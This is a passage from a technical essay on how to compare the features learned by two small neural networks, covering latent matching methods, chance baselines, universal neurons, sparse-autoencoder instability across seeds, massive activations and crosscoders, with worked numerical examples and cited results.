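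The Hungarian algorithm pairs A1 with B2, A2 with B1, A3 with B3 and A4 with B4, for a total correlation of 2.45. It does not pair A1 with B1, which have the strongest correlation in the table (0.90), because A2 would then be left with a correlation of only 0.20. A4 and B4, with a correlation of 0.10, are paired only because every latent must have a partner, so the threshold has to be applied after the pairing, and the other three pairs pass it.

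A stricter rule accepts a pair only if each latent is the other's best match. Only the pairs (A1, B1) and (A3, B3) qualify, so the match rate is two in four. The same matrix and threshold have now given match rates of 100%, 75% and 50%.

Latents A3 and A4 show why the methods differ. If they never fire together, the squares of their correlations with B3 add up to 0.49 + 0.36 = 0.85, so together they account for 85% of the variance of B3, as they would if A's dictionary had split one feature in two. Best-match pairing counts both halves as found, while one-to-one pairing counts one as missing.

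Best-match pairing is better for testing whether a feature exists anywhere in the other network, and one-to-one pairing is better for counting how many features the networks share. A study that uses best matches should report them in both directions, along with how many latents share a partner, since a single broad latent in B could be the best match for dozens in A.

### How good a match chance produces

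The best of many random directions is never perpendicular to a given one. Take a fixed direction and a random one in $d$ dimensions, and choose the axes so that the fixed direction is the first axis. The cosine between them is then the first coordinate of the random unit vector. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$, and the cosine has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$. In high dimensions it is nearly Gaussian. The best of $n$ random directions therefore has a cosine of about

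$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\max(z_1,\dots,z_n)\big]}{\sqrt d},$$

where the $z_i$ are independent standard normal variables. For $n$ = 512 the expected maximum is about 3.04, so in a 64-dimensional stream the best match by chance is about 3.04/8, or 0.38. With 4,096 latents it is about 0.45.

Some latents do better than these averages. Two dictionaries of 512 latents each form 262,144 pairs. In 64 dimensions, a random pair has a cosine above 0.5 with a probability of about 0.000011, so about three pairs would pass that threshold by chance. Chance levels are higher if the activations occupy only part of the space. If all the decoder directions lay in the same 16 dimensions, the best of 512 would average about 0.7. A researcher can allow for this by replacing B's directions with random ones that have the same covariance and recording the best cosines they produce.

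Correlations between rarely active latents have a similar problem. For two latents that are either on or off and seldom on, the correlation is approximately

$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{k_1k_2}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the numbers of tokens on which each fires and $m$ is the number they share. If both fire on three tokens, a single shared token gives a correlation of 0.33.

Lan and colleagues used 30,000 tokens to match dictionaries of 32,768 latents. A latent that fires once in 10,000 tokens would fire on about three of them. If all the other dictionary's latents were equally rare and unrelated to it, about ten would still share one of its three tokens by chance. Lan and colleagues discarded pairs with a correlation below 0.1 and pairs whose five most activating tokens had no word in common, but a chance pair like this could pass both filters. Chance pairs probably did little harm in this study,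 because randomly paired latents lower its similarity scores, but they would inflate a match rate. With ten times as many tokens, each latent would fire about 30 times, and a single shared token would give a correlation of only 0.03.

The control with shuffled inputs provides a threshold without such assumptions. The researcher recomputes the correlation matrix with the two networks' texts shuffled against each other and records each latent's best match. She then groups the latents by how often they fire and sets each group's threshold at the 99th percentile of its best-match correlations. A single threshold would be too lenient for latents that fire rarely and too strict for those that fire often. About 1% of latents, or 41 out of 4,096, still pass by chance, which is negligible if 3,000 pass but not if 100 do.

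This control tests only whether a match is better than chance, so two latents that just detect the word "the" will pass it. A stricter version swaps activations only between positions that hold the same token, which leaves the correlation between single-token detectors unchanged. Only latents whose correlation drops under this swap depend on context in the same way in both networks.

### From one-layer twins to Mamba

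The closest precedent for comparing two small transformers trained on the same task is a study that Bricken and colleagues published in October 2023. They used two one-layer transformers with 512 MLP neurons each and trained a separate dictionary of 4,096 latents on each network's neuron activations. They then matched each latent with the latent from the other network whose activations correlated with it most strongly, and did the same for single neurons. The median correlation was 0.72 for latents and 0.46 for neurons.

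The gap suggests that latents are a better unit for comparison than neurons, but the comparison slightly favors latents because each had 4,096 candidates to choose from, while each neuron had only 512. Half the latents also had no match above 0.72. Bricken and colleagues say this could be because the dictionaries split features differently or because the networks learned different features. To tell these explanations apart, we would need to know how well two dictionaries for the same network match.

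Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) made that comparison for a larger model in *Towards Universality*. They mainly aimed to compare Pythia-160m, a 12-layer transformer, with Mamba-130m, which has no attention and carries a running summary of the text from token to token. They trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents at every layer of each network and ran both networks on a million tokens. For each Pythia latent, they took the highest correlation with any latent at any layer of Mamba.

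| Compared with Pythia-160m | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same network, with dictionaries from another seed | 0.806 |
| A Pythia-160m trained from another seed | 0.725 |
| Mamba-130m | 0.681 |
| Random dictionaries with matching sparsity | Below 0.196 |

Most of the shortfall from perfect agreement appears even when both sets of features come from the same network. Changing the network's seed lowers the average by another 0.08, and changing the architecture lowers it by a further 0.04. Bricken and colleagues' 0.72 therefore seems weaker evidence that a quarter of what the twins learned is different, although it is a median for a one-layer model and the figure here is an average over 12 layers. Searching every layer also gives each latent more possible matches than searching one layer would.

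The averages also depend on the dictionaries. When Wang and colleagues quadrupled the sparsity penalty, the score for twins rose from 0.717 to 0.766 and the same-network score rose from 0.800 to 0.833. With an SAE that keeps a fixed number of latents active, the score for twins fell to 0.680 and the same-network score fell to 0.726. A match rate therefore means little unless the same-network baseline is reported with it.

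The direction of the search made almost no difference for the twins, which averaged 0.72 one way and 0.71 the other. It mattered more for dissimilar networks. The average was 0.68 from Pythia to Mamba and 0.74 from Mamba to Pythia, a difference Wang and colleagues attribute to Mamba having a larger share of simple features in its early layers. In another comparison, with a network called RWKV, the averages were 0.61 and 0.49.

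Simpler latents tended to have higher correlations, both between twins and between architectures. Wang and colleagues measured complexity by having a language model, GPT-4o, score each latent's most activating examples. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly fire on single words, letters or punctuation marks. Many pairs between 0.3 and 0.8 respond to the same theme but respond most strongly to different instances of it, as in the example with reversed strengths. Most latents with correlations below about 0.2 had no clear interpretation.

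To control for complexity, Wang and colleagues subtracted each Pythia latent's best correlation in the twin from its best correlation in Mamba. The two correlations differed by less than 0.05 for more than 60% of latents. Some of the rest matched much better in the twin, but Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature as specific to one architecture, because a low correlation can mean either that a feature is missing or that it is abstract and the networks weight it differently. They warn that methods that train one dictionary on two networks could also mistake such abstract features for missing ones.

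### Universal neurons

A researcher can also match neurons directly, without dictionaries. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) did this with five GPT-2 medium models, each with 24 layers and trained from a different seed. They correlated each of the 98,304 MLP neurons in one network with every neuron in the other four across 100 million tokens.

Their baseline was not shuffled inputs. They mixed the neurons of each layer by a random matrix, which amounts roughly to a rotation, and found each neuron's best correlation with these mixtures. The excess correlation of neuron $i$ is

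$$\varrho_i=\frac14\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{ij}^{(m)}-\max_j \bar\rho_{ij}^{(m)}\Big),$$

where $m$ runs over the four other networks, $\rho$ is the correlation with a real neuron and $\bar\rho$ the correlation with a mixture. If the networks shared information only at the level of whole layers, a mixture would do about as well as a neuron and the excess would be near zero. A neuron with an average best match of 0.8 and a baseline of 0.2 has an excess of 0.6. A neuron with 0.9 and 0.45 has an excess of only 0.45, although its match is closer, so the score measures how far single neurons stand out and not how similar they are.

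Only 1,253 neurons (about 1.3%) had an excess above 0.5. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160m and 4.16% in GPT-2 small, a difference that Gurnee and colleagues could not explain. They conclude that single neurons are the wrong unit for understanding most of what a network does. This is consistent with the low correlations between neurons in Bricken and colleagues' two models.

The few universal neurons tend to have unusually large weights and to fire rarely but strongly, as a neuron devoted to one feature would. Most have a clear interpretation, such as responding to medical text or to a comma in the previous position. Their matches are also consistent across seeds. For neurons above the threshold, the best correlation was on average only 0.105 higher in the most similar network than in the least similar one.

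Some neurons within a model seem to be duplicates. GPT-2 medium had 105 neurons that respond to the start of a text. If a second model trained on the same task had only 80, one-to-one matching would have to leave 25 of the 105 unmatched or pair them with unrelated neurons, even though the second model has the same feature. Gurnee and colleagues found few exact copies when they compared weights, and suggest that the duplicates may all respond to the same common feature while also responding to different rare ones.

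Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.5 is arbitrary. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) later measured how much the results depend on it in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, which examined five seeds of GPT-2 small at three points in training, using 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Excess above 0.6 | Excess above 0.5 | Excess above 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.00% | 4.74% | 9.58% |
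| 200,000 | 2.35% | 5.56% | 10.99% |
| 300,000 | 2.41% | 5.71% | 11.33% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 multiplies the share of universal neurons by almost five, while tripling the training time raises it by about a fifth. A plot of the whole distribution would be more informative than any single percentage. Nandan and colleagues' figures are not directly comparable with the 4.16% above, because they applied the threshold to each pair of networks and then averaged the shares, whereas Gurnee and colleagues averaged the correlations before applying the threshold.

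Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. Nandan and colleagues also report that zeroing all universal neurons changes the model's predictions substantially, while zeroing all the others changes them very little. The second result would mean that GPT-2 small can lose about 94% of its MLP neurons with almost no harm, which is hard to believe. The experiment needs to be repeated with equal numbers of neurons in both groups before it counts as evidence that shared neurons matter more.

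### Do matched features have the same arrangement?

Pairing latents by activity does not show whether their directions are arranged similarly in the two networks. Lan and colleagues (2024) tested this by computing SVCCA and RSA on best-match pairs from language models of different sizes.

In a comparison of two Gemma models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, a pair of middle layers reached an SVCCA score of 0.70 and an RSA score of 0.195. Shuffled pairings gave 0.009 and 0.0004. Both results are far above chance, but the SVCCA score is higher because SVCCA allows the directions to be stretched as well as rotated, while RSA compares the distances between latents, which stretching would change. The arrangements of the matched features in the two models are therefore related, but they are far from rotated copies of each other.

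The scores describe only part of each dictionary. Lan and colleagues removed pairs where several latents shared a partner, and pairs where either latent responded most to punctuation, spaces or padding. Typically about 20% of the pairs remained. Filtering can remove false matches. For example, two latents may be paired because both fire on an exclamation mark, even though one responds to the names before it and the other to the food before it. However, the filters were chosen partly because they raised the scores.

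The effect of filtering matched pairs is clearest in the one-layer story model. The SVCCA score between its two dictionaries was initially 0.73 or 0.80, depending on the direction of matching. When Lan and colleagues removed pairs that respond to full stops and padding, both scores rose to 0.94. Removing pairs associated with seven randomly chosen tokens left the score at 0.73, so the improvement does not come from simply having fewer pairs. Preventing latents from sharing a partner also raised the score between two layers of Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m from 0.03 to 0.35.

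Matched features can have highly correlated activations without being arranged similarly in the two models. Some sets of pairs had an average correlation of about 0.6 but an SVCCA score near 0.03. This is a reason to compute both measures when comparing two small transformers, and to report the SVCCA score for all matched pairs before reporting it for a selected subset.

### The choice of inputs

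Two latents can look identical on one set of inputs and different on another. In a bracket-matching network, suppose one latent fires whenever at least one bracket is open and another fires only when exactly one is open. On strings nested at most one deep, they fire at the same positions, so their correlation is 1. On strings where a quarter of positions have no open bracket, a quarter have one and half have two or more, the correlation is 0.33. A match can also disappear because the inputs never activate the latents, as when a text has no Arabic and the Arabic-script latents of both networks never fire.

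A few extreme tokens can make unrelated latents look like a match. Suppose two unrelated latents each fire with strength 1 on a random tenth of tokens, but both also fire with strength 50 on the first token of every text. If each text has 100 tokens, the correlation between the latents exceeds 0.99. Leaving out the first token reduces it to about zero. This is one reason to exclude opening and padding tokens before computing the correlation matrix, rather than only filtering the pairs afterwards.

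Wang and colleagues repeated their comparison on code and on a second collection of web text:

| Text | Pythia and Mamba | Twins | One network, two dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SlimPajama (mixed text) | 0.681 | 0.725 | 0.806 |
| Code from GitHub | 0.745 | 0.782 | 0.806 |
| OpenWebText | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

The average for twins is 0.057 higher on code than on mixed text, which is more than the 0.044 gap between twins and Mamba on mixed text. A researcher who tested one pair of networks on code and another on prose could therefore rank the pairs wrongly. Code may score higher because it repeats a small set of symbols, and features that detect single symbols match well, though Wang and colleagues do not test this. They describe the texts as training datasets, so the dictionaries may have changed along with the inputs. The same-network average is identical to three decimals in the first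 two rows, so they may not have recomputed it for code. If they did not, the apparent narrowing of the gap between twins and this baseline means little.

Lan and colleagues changed only the inputs used for matching and found much smaller effects. Their similarity scores for Pythia-70m and Pythia-160m were slightly higher on OpenWebText than on RedPajama and changed little when the number of tokens rose to 90,000. Both are general collections that contain ordinary English, so switching between them was an easier test than switching to code.

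On modular addition the problem largely disappears, because a researcher can run both networks on every possible input and compute the correlations exactly. For brackets, she can sample strings separately at each nesting depth and report a match rate per depth. If the features match on shallow strings but not on deep ones, the networks have probably learned different features that only deep strings can distinguish, and averaging over all depths would hide that difference.

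## How much disagreement the dictionary itself creates

Some latents have no match in the other twin only because that twin's dictionary missed the feature. Comparing two dictionaries trained on the same network shows how common this is.

### Two dictionaries for one network

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They matched the SAEs' latents twice with the Hungarian algorithm, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions (the weights that determine when a latent fires). They count a latent as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

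Two dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, trained on one MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. The rate was higher for dictionaries of 32,768 latents on Pythia-160m. The paper gives 42%, but a blog post on the project from EleutherAI, where both researchers work, gives 53% for what looks like the same setup, so neither figure should be treated as precise.

Agreement fell as the dictionary grew wider and as more latents were active per token, and rose with longer training. The share of latents without a counterpart fell slowly as more dictionaries were added. With nine dictionaries for the same Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no counterpart in the other eight.

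Many unmatched latents are easy to interpret. One fires on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it fires. Its similarity to its assigned partner in the second dictionary was only 0.10. If the dictionaries had come from two networks trained on the same task, a researcher could easily have concluded that only one network had learned about Supreme Court citations.

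To measure how reliably latents recur, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other dictionaries had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. The average latent recurred in about 75% of them, but few latents were close to that average. About 52% recurred in at least 95% of the dictionaries, and 10% in at most 5%.

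The latents that seldom recurred fired less than half as often as the reliable ones, and their descriptions more often mentioned fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. More training reduced their number only up to a point, and about 8% of latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

### ReLU and TopK

The ReLU SAE described earlier keeps activity sparse by penalising its total. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and keeps only the $k$ most active latents for each token. Paulo and Belrose found more agreement between ReLU dictionaries, even at similar sparsity. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same on GPT-2, where they also tested JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent:

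| SAE type | Active latents per token | EV | Recur in at most 5% of dictionaries | Recur in at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU dictionaries reconstruct the activations less well for a given number of active latents. But the second and third rows have almost the same EV, and the ReLU dictionary is still more stable.

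*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), which argues for making dictionaries consistent, reports the opposite result on Pythia-160m. Song and colleagues paired latents one to one and averaged the absolute cosines of the pairs. TopK and a close variant scored highest, with TopK at about 0.80. The ReLU dictionaries had many latents that rarely fired and matched poorly, which lowered their average. Song and colleagues also chose the settings for each type that gave the most agreement. Either the rarely firing latents or the choice of settings could explain the conflict, but no experiment has tested them under one protocol. Until one does, using the same type of SAE and the same settings throughout matters more for comparing twins than which type is used.

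### Splitting, absorption and composition

The simplest way two good dictionaries can differ is splitting, where one has several specific latents for what the other covers with one. Suppose a network represents capital and lowercase L along directions 60 degrees apart, and does the same for S. One dictionary has a latent for each case of L and a single latent midway between the two cases of S. Another has a single midway latent for L and a latent for each case of S. Each midway latent has a cosine of 0.87 with both of the directions it covers. Best-match pairing therefore finds a good partner for all three latents in each dictionary, but one-to-one pairing finds good partners for only two.

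Splitting of this kind can't explain most of the disagreement, because Paulo and Belrose, and also Gerasimov and colleagues, found nearly the same set of shared latents whichever pairing method they used.

In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general one on some inputs. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* demonstrates this with four planted features in perpendicular directions. Feature 0 was active on 25% of inputs, and feature 1 on 5%, always together with feature 0. The SAE learned one latent for feature 0 that did not fire when feature 1 was present. On those inputs, a second latent, pointing midway between the two features, fired alone with an activation of 1.42. Two separate latents would have had a total activation of 2, so absorption lowers the sparsity penalty.

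Absorption also seems too mild to leave many latents unmatched. If only one of two dictionaries absorbed feature 1, their latents for feature 0 would fire on 25% and 20% of inputs but still correlate at 0.87. EleutherAI suggested absorption in a blog post as a cause of the disagreement between seeds, but Paulo and Belrose doubt in their paper that it is the main one. Earlier work found more absorption when fewer latents are active and when training lasts longer, but both changes increased agreement in Paulo and Belrose's tests.

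Composition occurs when a dictionary learns combinations of features instead of the separate features. Suppose every input has one colour (red or blue) and one shape (circle or square), and the four features have perpendicular directions and strength 1. A dictionary of four latents could have one for each colour and shape, or one for each combination, such as "red circle". Both reconstruct every input exactly. The first needs a total activity of 2 per input and the second only 1.41, so the sparsity penalty in a ReLU SAE favours the combinations. A TopK SAE with $k=2$ has the same loss with either dictionary, so which one it learns can depend on the seed.

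In this example, one-to-one pairing at the usual cosine threshold of 0.7 could match all four latents even though none means the same thing in both dictionaries, because "red" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.71. Correlating their activations distinguishes them better. If all combinations are equally common, "red" fires on half the inputs and "red circle" on a quarter, and their correlation is 0.58.

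### Many descriptions of one subspace

Two dictionaries can also describe the same plane with different directions. Three latents 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in a plane, using at most two of them at a time. Rotating all three by 60 degrees works equally well, but the best cosine between the old and new latents is only 0.5, so the usual threshold counts none of them as matching. This ambiguity can arise in modular addition, where each frequency has its own plane.

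Gerasimov and colleagues tested the idea with 100 planted features in 32 dimensions. They gave 80 of the features unrelated directions and placed the other 20 in a single plane. The dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but latents for the other 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time.

Gerasimov and colleagues think something similar happens in GPT-2. A subspace fitted to the unstable latents of one dictionary also captured the unstable latents of the others well. But its effective size was about 60% of the available dimensions, and even a random subspace of that size would capture about 60% of the variance of any set of directions, so the evidence is weaker than in the example with a plane. They say it does not prove that every unstable latent arises this way.

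### What reconstruction leaves open

Reconstruction scores don't reveal any of these problems. In the planted-feature test described earlier, three of the four SAE types recovered at most 9% of the features despite an EV of about 0.71. When Korznikov and colleagues made all the features equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, but the other three types still failed. One of them, BatchTopK, recovered 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine above 0.8, with an EV of about 0.67. TopK's success shows that the features were recoverable, although it had the advantage of a $k$ that matched the true average number of active features.

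Korznikov and colleagues then built baselines for real language models by preventing part of each SAE from learning. One baseline kept the decoder directions fixed at random values, another kept them close to their random starting values, and a third kept the encoder fixed. These baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on standard tests: 0.87 against 0.90 for how well descriptions predicted the latents' activity, 0.69 against 0.72 for detecting concepts with single latents, and 0.73 against 0.72 for targeted edits of the model's knowledge.

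Two of these SAEs with decoders fixed at different random directions would have almost no latents in common. With 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the size used here, the cosine between a latent and its closest match in the other SAE would average about 0.09. So even if the twin networks are identical, good scores for both dictionaries are no reason to expect their latents to match.

### A few very large activations

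Many language models have a few enormous activations, often at the first token of a text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied how these activations affect dictionaries. In the middle layers of the ten models they tested, a single direction, the first principal component (PC1), accounted for 70 to 99.9% of the variance.

A TopK SAE can reconstruct PC1 in many ways. Suppose PC1 is the first axis of a three-dimensional space and the activation is (6, 0, 0). One latent along that axis reconstructs it with a strength of 6. Two latents along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with a strength of 5, also reconstruct it because their second coordinates cancel. A dictionary trained from another seed could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. The cosine between a latent from the first pair and one from the second is only 0.36, so the latents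 don't match.

Removing one latent from a pair can leave a large error in a direction that was empty before, as with (3, 4, 0) in the example. Such latents therefore look important when a researcher ranks each latent by how much removing it raises the model's loss. In five of the ten models, separate dictionaries shared only 5 to 11% of the 50 most important latents, compared with 47 to 63% of all latents.

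This seems to contradict Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that removing stable latents from GPT-2's dictionary hurt reconstruction and predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Both results can hold if the problem is confined to a small group of latents. Delisle and Tan found that the latents that jointly reconstruct PC1 make up only about 1% of a dictionary. Across all latents, importance and reproducibility had a weak positive correlation.

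PC1 also inflates explained variance (EV). If PC1 holds 99% of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it perfectly, the SAE can have an EV of 0.998 while missing a fifth of the remaining variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionary explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

Delisle and Tan fix both problems by removing PC1 before training the SAE and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised agreement on the top 50 latents from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Adding a small penalty on total activity also worked on GPT-2, raising agreement from 6.4% to 94.9% with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction.

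Agreement over the whole dictionary stayed between 44 and 68%, so very large activations explain only a small part of the disagreement between seeds. They matter most when a researcher compares only the latents with the largest effects. Before training dictionaries on the two networks, she should check how much of each network's activation variance lies along its first principal component and, if the share is above about 90%, remove that direction from each.

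### Correcting for the dictionaries

To separate the two sources of disagreement, the researcher trains two dictionaries on each twin, using a different seed for each of the four. Comparing the two dictionaries trained on the same twin gives the same-network baseline $s$. Comparing dictionaries across the twins gives four cross-network match rates, which average to $c$.

Suppose the second twin has a share $u$ of the features that the first twin's latents represent. Suppose also that a new dictionary recovers any feature its network has with probability $s$. The match rate across networks should then be $c = us$, so

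$$u=\frac{c}{s}.$$

If $s$ is 0.53 and $c$ is 0.45, then $u$ is about 0.85. Of the first twin's latents, 55% have no match, but the second network lacks only 15% of the features. The remaining 40% are features that it has and its dictionary missed, so most of the apparent difference belongs to the dictionaries. If $c$ is only 0.10, the estimate changes completely:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
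| Same-network baseline, $s$ | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Cross-network match rate, $c$ | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Features the second network has, $u$ | 0.85 | 0.19 |
| Latents without a match, $1-c$ | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Missing from the second network, $1-u$ | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| Present but missed by its dictionary, $u-c$ | 0.40 | 0.09 |

Subtracting the rates would be misleading in the second case. It would attribute 0.47 of the 0.90 to the dictionaries, which is correct only if the second network has every feature that a new dictionary would have missed anyway.

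The formula only works with match rates. Average correlations, such as those Wang and colleagues reported, show whether a gap exists, but dividing one by another does not give a share of features.

### Limits of the correction

The main weakness is the assumption that all features are equally easy to recover. The results from GPT-2 show that some latents recur almost always and others almost never. In the extreme case, 53% of latents would always recur and the rest never would. A cross-network rate of 0.45 would then show that the second network has 85% of the features behind the reliable latents, but not whether it has any of the other features.

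It is therefore better to apply the correction to individual latents. With about 20 dictionaries for the first twin, the researcher can select the latents that recur in at least 95% of them and look for those in the second twin. If there are 2,000 such latents and the networks have the same features, one dictionary for the second twin could still miss up to 100 by chance. With two independent dictionaries, about five would be absent from both. This assumes a feature is equally easy to recover in both networks, which may be false if one represents it more weakly.

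The baseline also depends on the amount of training data. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries trained on less data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one SAE type on Gemma-2-2B, the share of closely matched latents was 2% at 5 million tokens and 29% at 50 million, although reconstruction even at 5 million was close to that of the full dictionary. With a baseline of 2%, the ratio $c/s$ would be mostly noise. McCann trained his Pythia dictionaries on far fewer tokens than that, so they are probably unsuitable for this correction.

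Chance matches raise both rates, which inflates $u$ most when the cross-network rate is low. If 5% of latents match by chance, subtracting 0.05 from both rates lowers $u$ from 0.85 to 0.83 in the first case and from 0.19 to 0.10 in the second.

Both rates must also be computed with the same measure on the same inputs. Matching features by activation correlation is safer than matching them by decoder direction, because errors in the fitted rotation would lower only $c$ and look like a real difference between the models.

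No baseline can reveal features that every dictionary misses, such as most of the rare ones in the test with planted features by Korznikov and colleagues. Two dictionaries could agree well on the frequent features even if the networks differed in all the rare ones.

### Should dictionaries be consistent?

Song and colleagues argue that researchers should make agreement between seeds a main goal and report it routinely, because otherwise they have to interpret the latents again for each new dictionary. They also found that matched latents with similar directions have similar meanings. A language model rated the similarity of paired descriptions at 8.3 out of 10 on average when the cosine was above 0.58, and at 1.7 when it was about 0.1 or less.

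As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Automated descriptions can still score well on such a model, but the share of latents that were stable across seeds fell sharply. This is further evidence that comparing seeds can reveal problems that automated descriptions miss.

Paulo and Belrose conclude instead from the disagreement that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, not a list of the network's true features. Barez and colleagues take a similar view but still recommend reporting stability across seeds. Song and colleagues reply that a useful division is more useful when it is stable. They accept exploratory work with one dictionary but want claims about causes or safety to be supported by measurements of stability.

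Some conclusions don't require stable latents. *PhysSAE (2026)* trained three dictionaries on each of several small networks that solve physics equations. Matched latents had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.35, but networks trained from different seeds had similar scores on a measure of how localised causal effects are.

Agreement can also be a poor guide to correctness. In one of the planted tests by Song and colleagues, dictionaries with twice as many latents as features scored 0.95 for recovering the true features but only 0.77 for agreeing with each other. Conversely, dictionaries can agree without recovering the true features. In the example with colours and shapes, a sparsity penalty would lead every ReLU dictionary to the same combinations instead of the separate features. This may partly explain why ReLU dictionaries are more stable in some studies.

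Shared starting weights can also raise agreement, as they may have done for McCann's dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose learned that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, started from the same seed. They suspect this explains why another team could match latents between neighbouring layers.

Higher agreement between dictionaries helps in comparing twins if it doesn't come from shared starting weights, because a missing match is then more likely to reflect the network. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization (2026)* tries to raise agreement by constraining the SAE's weights. Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the latents from several dictionaries, removed near-duplicates, kept those that recurred most often and trained the result briefly. The new dictionary had few unstable latents and nearly the same EV as an ordinary one. A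 researcher could build one for each twin, but would have to train several dictionaries first and leave out many of the rarely active latents.

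## One dictionary trained on both networks

A crosscoder learns one set of latents for both networks at once, so there are no separate dictionaries to match. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton et al., 2024) introduced the method partly to follow features through the layers of one language model, and also used it to compare models.

### How a crosscoder works

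1. The researcher runs both networks on the same text and records their activations, $x_A$ and $x_B$, at the same token and layer.
2. Each network has its own encoder, a matrix that turns the activation into one number per latent. Adding the two sets of numbers and a bias, then applying ReLU, gives a single list of activities:

$$f=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e^A x_A+W_e^B x_B+b_e\big).$$

3. Each network also has its own decoder, which reconstructs its activation from that one list:

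$$\hat x_A=b_d^A+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^A,\qquad \hat x_B=b_d^B+\sum_i f_i\,d_i^B.$$

4. Training minimises the reconstruction errors of both networks plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal L=\lVert x_A-\hat x_A\rVert^2+\lVert x_B-\hat x_B\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert\big).$$

Every decoder direction in the SAE described earlier has length 1, but the lengths can vary in a crosscoder because they show how strongly each network represents the feature. The penalty multiplies each activity by these lengths, so training can't reduce the penalty just by halving the activities and doubling the lengths.

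The relative decoder norm of a latent is network A's share of the total length:

$$r_i=\frac{\lVert d_i^A\rVert}{\lVert d_i^A\rVert+\lVert d_i^B\rVert}.$$

Suppose A's activation is (3, 4) and B's is (−4, 3), which is A's rotated by 90 degrees. A latent has encoder weights (0.3, 0.4) for A and (−0.4, 0.3) for B. Each network contributes 2.5, so the latent's activity is 5. With decoder directions (0.6, 0.8) for A and (−0.8, 0.6) for B, the latent reconstructs both activations exactly. If λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.1 × 5 × (1 + 1) = 1. The relative decoder norm is 0.5, so the latent is shared, although the cosine between its two decoder directions is 0.

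If B represented the feature half as strongly, its activation would be (−2, 1.5). At the same activity of 5, B's direction would be (−0.4, 0.3), which has length 0.5. The relative decoder norm would then be 1/1.5, or 0.67. If B did not represent the feature at all, its best direction would be zero and the relative decoder norm would be 1.

These values mean little unless the two networks' activations have similar lengths overall. If all of B's activations were three times as long as A's, a feature that mattered equally in both would have a relative decoder norm of 0.25. Lindsey and colleagues therefore normalised the activations at each layer before training their cross-layer crosscoder, and doing the same makes sense for twins.

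### Why crosscoders favour shared latents

The penalty uses the sum of the two decoder lengths, but it could instead use the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose both networks have a feature that needs a decoder direction of length 1. With the sum, one shared latent adds 2 to the penalty per unit of activity, the same as two exclusive latents together. With the square root, the shared latent adds only 1.41, which would encourage merging latents even when separate ones would give a slightly better reconstruction. Lindsey and colleagues used the sum, and suggest the square root only for work where finding features specific to one layer or model is unimportant.

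Even with the sum, a dictionary of limited size favours shared features. A latent for a shared feature reduces the error in both networks, so an equally strong exclusive feature has to be active twice as often for its latent to reduce the total error as much. In tests with planted features, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*) found that every type of crosscoder they trained learned exclusive features later than shared ones, which is probably a result of this. Stopping training early would therefore make twins look more alike than they are.

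The bias is probably stronger in crosscoders that limit the number of active latents, because a shared latent takes up only one of the allowed number, while two exclusive latents for the same feature take up two.

### Why the networks need no prior rotation

Suppose we rotate B's activations by an orthogonal matrix $Q$. We can replace B's encoder $W_e^B$ with $W_e^BQ^\top$ and each of its decoder directions $d_i^B$ with $Qd_i^B$. The encoder's output does not change, because $W_e^BQ^\top Qx_B=W_e^Bx_B$, and the errors and decoder lengths stay the same. Any crosscoder for the original pair therefore has an equally good counterpart for the rotated pair. A researcher can skip the Procrustes fit even if twins differ by a nearly random rotation, as McCann proposes.

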